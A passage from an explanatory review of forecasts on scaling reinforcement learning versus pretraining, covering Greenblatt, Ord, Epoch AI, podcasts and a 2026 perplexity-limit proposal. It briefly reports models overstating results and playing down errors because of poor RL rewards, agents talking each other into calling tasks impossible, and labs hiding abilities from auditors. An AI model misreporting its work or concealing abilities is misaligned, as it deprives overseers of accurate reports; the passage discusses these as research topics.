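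To get so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification and a grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. Software is plentiful, and copying a large program requires a model to follow instructions precisely and recover from its own mistakes over a long period. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need exact copies. They also doubted that the method would lead to full automation of work.

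Labs did move to large numbers of environments, as forecast. The gains in general ability are less clear, since experiments on transfer have had mixed results and labs still buy environments for particular programs. There is also no public sign that replication training became the main source of tasks, since the best-documented pipelines start from bug fixes. Mechanize sells environments, so it had a commercial reason to expect that labs would need many.

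### The argument that the trend already includes RL

Later in 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* that better RL environments would be important but were already part of the trend. He was replying to people who argued that labs had scaled RL compute on poor environments, and that capability would jump once the labs got good ones.

The reasoning depends on what labs would otherwise do with the same effort. A lab that starts investing heavily in environments takes staff and money from other work, so if that work was nearly as useful, the overall pace hardly changes. Suppose a lab's usual projects would bring ten points of progress a year and it moves a fifth of its effort to environments. The total rises to 10.4 points if environments are 20% more productive than the usual projects, and to 18 if they are five times as productive. Someone who expects a burst of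 progress has to believe something like the second case, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence for it.

Greenblatt supports this with a base rate. In about 20 years, perhaps two advances massively broke the trend in AI: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. One break every ten years means about a 10% chance in any given year. Greenblatt would also accept one every 7 years or one every 20, which gives 13% or 5%. RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above the trend, but Greenblatt doesn't count them as a massive break.

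Progress might also jump if labs stopped botching their largest training runs, which they often do because they get only one or a few attempts at each new scale. Greenblatt estimated that compute and better algorithms together were worth a 16-fold increase in compute each year. At that rate, avoiding mistakes that wasted three-quarters of a run would be equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, or only half a year of progress. A lab could hardly lose more than that, since it could train at a quarter of the scale until it had fixed the problems.

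Others pointed to a rumoured advance in checking answers, said to be behind OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was worth less than three months of progress in agentic software engineering, partly because Google DeepMind had done about as well at the Olympiad, probably without it.

The argument could fail if environments are far more productive than anything else a lab could do, or if AI suddenly becomes able to build good ones by itself. It could also fail if the trend is about to flatten or to steepen sharply.

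The argument's weakest point is its choice of trend. Someone who used it to dismiss RL in early 2024 would have failed to predict most of the acceleration that followed. By the time Greenblatt wrote, the recent trend already included the first gains from RL, so it was a better guide to the effect of more RL than the trend in early 2024 had been.

The narrow forecast has held so far, because better environments alone have not produced a jump in capability. OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 is also a good test of the reasoning behind it. Pretraining loss began to fall much faster, but the capability indices stayed close to their trend, much as Greenblatt would have expected.

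The recent speedup at Anthropic makes the broader forecast of steady progress look less secure. METR's main explanation for the speedup is AI's help with research, which Greenblatt had treated as a separate route to faster progress, so the speedup doesn't show that the reasoning about environments was wrong.

### The end of cheap increases

Ord's argument about cost leads to a forecast that is easier to check. It predicts that once RL compute roughly equals pretraining compute, labs can no longer scale it up tenfold without a large increase in total training compute. For a lab at r = 0.1, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 1.8, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5.

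The disclosures fit this well, since the highest ratio any company has published is only about 1.7 in chip-hours, for Reflection's Beam. But labs disclose too little to rule out larger runs. The forecast is also about what more RL would cost, so it can be right even if a lab decides to pay for it.

Patel objected in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that labs would not need to teach models separate skills if human-like AI were close. It is still unclear whether he is right. Labs have kept scaling RL on checkable tasks since then, but they would do so whether or not human-like AI were close, as long as it improved their products.

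### Positions in 2026

By April 2026 Greenblatt expected pretraining to become more important again. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that better pretraining accounted for much of the improvement in the next models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud. If so, the gains would seem especially large on tasks where RL helps less, whereas progress in 2025 had come mainly on tasks that suited RL. Greenblatt also expected better pretraining to make RL moderately more effective.

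The first part of this forecast was right, most clearly at OpenAI. Greenblatt's guess about Mythos's training compute, first 1e27 FLOP and then perhaps 5e26, remains unconfirmed. The claim about which tasks would gain most is also hard to check, because the main capability indices mostly measure programming and mathematics.

According to the post, labs had hardly begun to scale RL that trains groups of AI agents to work together. With a great deal of inference compute, such groups could already complete some easily checked tasks that would take an expert months. But labs had not trained them well for this, and agents gave their helpers overly specific instructions or convinced each other that a task was impossible. New environments could fix these problems, so this kind of RL may have more to offer than its present scale suggests.

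In September 2026 Patel discussed the limits of current methods with Millidge, O'Neill and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI. The episode is subtitled "We're nowhere near the ceiling", but the subtitle doesn't identify which ceiling and is no basis for a forecast about RL compute. The participants' views were more mixed. According to 张, O'Neill compared AI progress to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which needed one new invention after another. In O'Neill's comparison, pretraining reached diminishing returns, RL then started a new curve that also has diminishing returns, and the two curves together looked like a straight line.

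This resembles Greenblatt's account of the trend, but O'Neill drew the less reassuring conclusion that progress could level off if continuing the trend requires another invention of that size and models trained with RL can't discover it. Millidge saw a nearer limit, since training on one base model eventually stops bringing gains and the lab has to build a new one. He doubted that models would remain good only at tasks in their environments, because RL already generalises in practice. Schulman considered transfer from checkable tasks to less checkable ones very important and very hard to predict.

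Their timelines differed accordingly. Schulman expected AI to outperform the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in three to four years, Millidge in about five and O'Neill in five to ten. Schulman and Millidge thought AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years, while O'Neill again said five to ten years. None of them derived these estimates from the amount of unused RL compute.

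Later that month, Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, asked whether labs were about to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Denain, of Epoch AI, did not think the labs' published measurements were strong evidence that they were. The most striking measurement showed OpenAI researchers' spending on the coding agent Codex doubling every month, but some of that growth might only reflect a move from ChatGPT, which the chart left out. METR's later finding about Anthropic makes an acceleration more credible, though a doubling in speed is still well short of self-sustaining progress.

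### Whether limits on pretraining would push labs towards RL

The size of RL's headroom became a policy question in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree to limit how well their models can predict text until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The proposed measure is perplexity, e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 gives a perplexity of 2.14, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.14 equally likely tokens.

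*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) assesses a simple limit under which labs would train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover supported the limit but preferred other ways of slowing AI, partly because it leaves post-training unrestricted. Existing pretrained models might already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AI despite the limit.

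Such a limit could also push labs towards much heavier RL, as Kaplan expects. A rough calculation suggests that the extra RL compute would make up for only part of the lost pretraining. If a lab that uses four times as much compute for pretraining as for RL moved all of it to RL, its RL compute would grow fivefold. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 4.5 to 6.5 index points, so a fivefold increase might bring 3 to 4.5, or about three to four months of progress at the recent pace. After that, with total compute growing fourfold a year, RL would add 3 to 4 points a year, roughly a quarter of the recent pace.

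This probably understates the effect, because labs would move researchers as well as chips. If they could regularly repeat Anthropic's gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which came with almost no change in loss, a limit on perplexity would slow them very little. A shift towards RL could also worsen the problems that the limit is meant to give labs time to solve. Greenblatt attributes several faults in current models' behavior, such as overstating results and playing down errors, to badly designed RL rewards.

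Continued post-training does have one advantage for the proposal. A limit on pretraining leads labs to accumulate better methods that they aren't allowed to use, and capability could rise very quickly when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues expect this overhang to be slightly smaller if post-training continues, because capability would keep rising in the meantime.

Labs could also evade the limit. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They suggest that auditors could use further training to bring out abilities that a lab had hidden.

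### Right predictions and right reasons

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Whether the reasoning was right |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: large gains from cheap RL, then spending in the billions | Gains came; spending probably did too | Yes |
| Amodei: fewer companies able to make good reasoning models | Wrong so far | No, companies could build on each other's models |
| Epoch AI: RL catches up within about a year | Right for some labs in chip-hours | Partly, the starting estimate was far too high |
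| Epoch AI: progress may then slow | At OpenAI for a time, not across the industry | Partly, other gains made up for it |
| Redwood Research: room for 30 times o3's RL compute | Unknown | Unknown, since it depends on o3's undisclosed compute |
| Barnett and colleagues: many environments produce general ability | Environments multiplied; general ability is uneven | Unproven, especially for replication training |
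| *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*: better environments won't push progress above trend | Right so far | Plausible, but it depends on the trend chosen |
| Ord: cheap increases end near parity | Consistent with disclosures | Yes, it follows from the arithmetic |
| *My picture of the present in AI*: pretraining drives the next models | Right at OpenAI, less clear at Anthropic | Probably |

The most accurate forecasts followed from budgets, which limit how long one part of training can grow faster than the total. Predicting the effect on capability also required knowing what labs would do once RL became expensive. In 2025 most of these forecasters treated RL as the main thing left to scale. Greenblatt asked whether pretraining was really finished, which turned out to be the most important question for OpenAI's progress in 2026.
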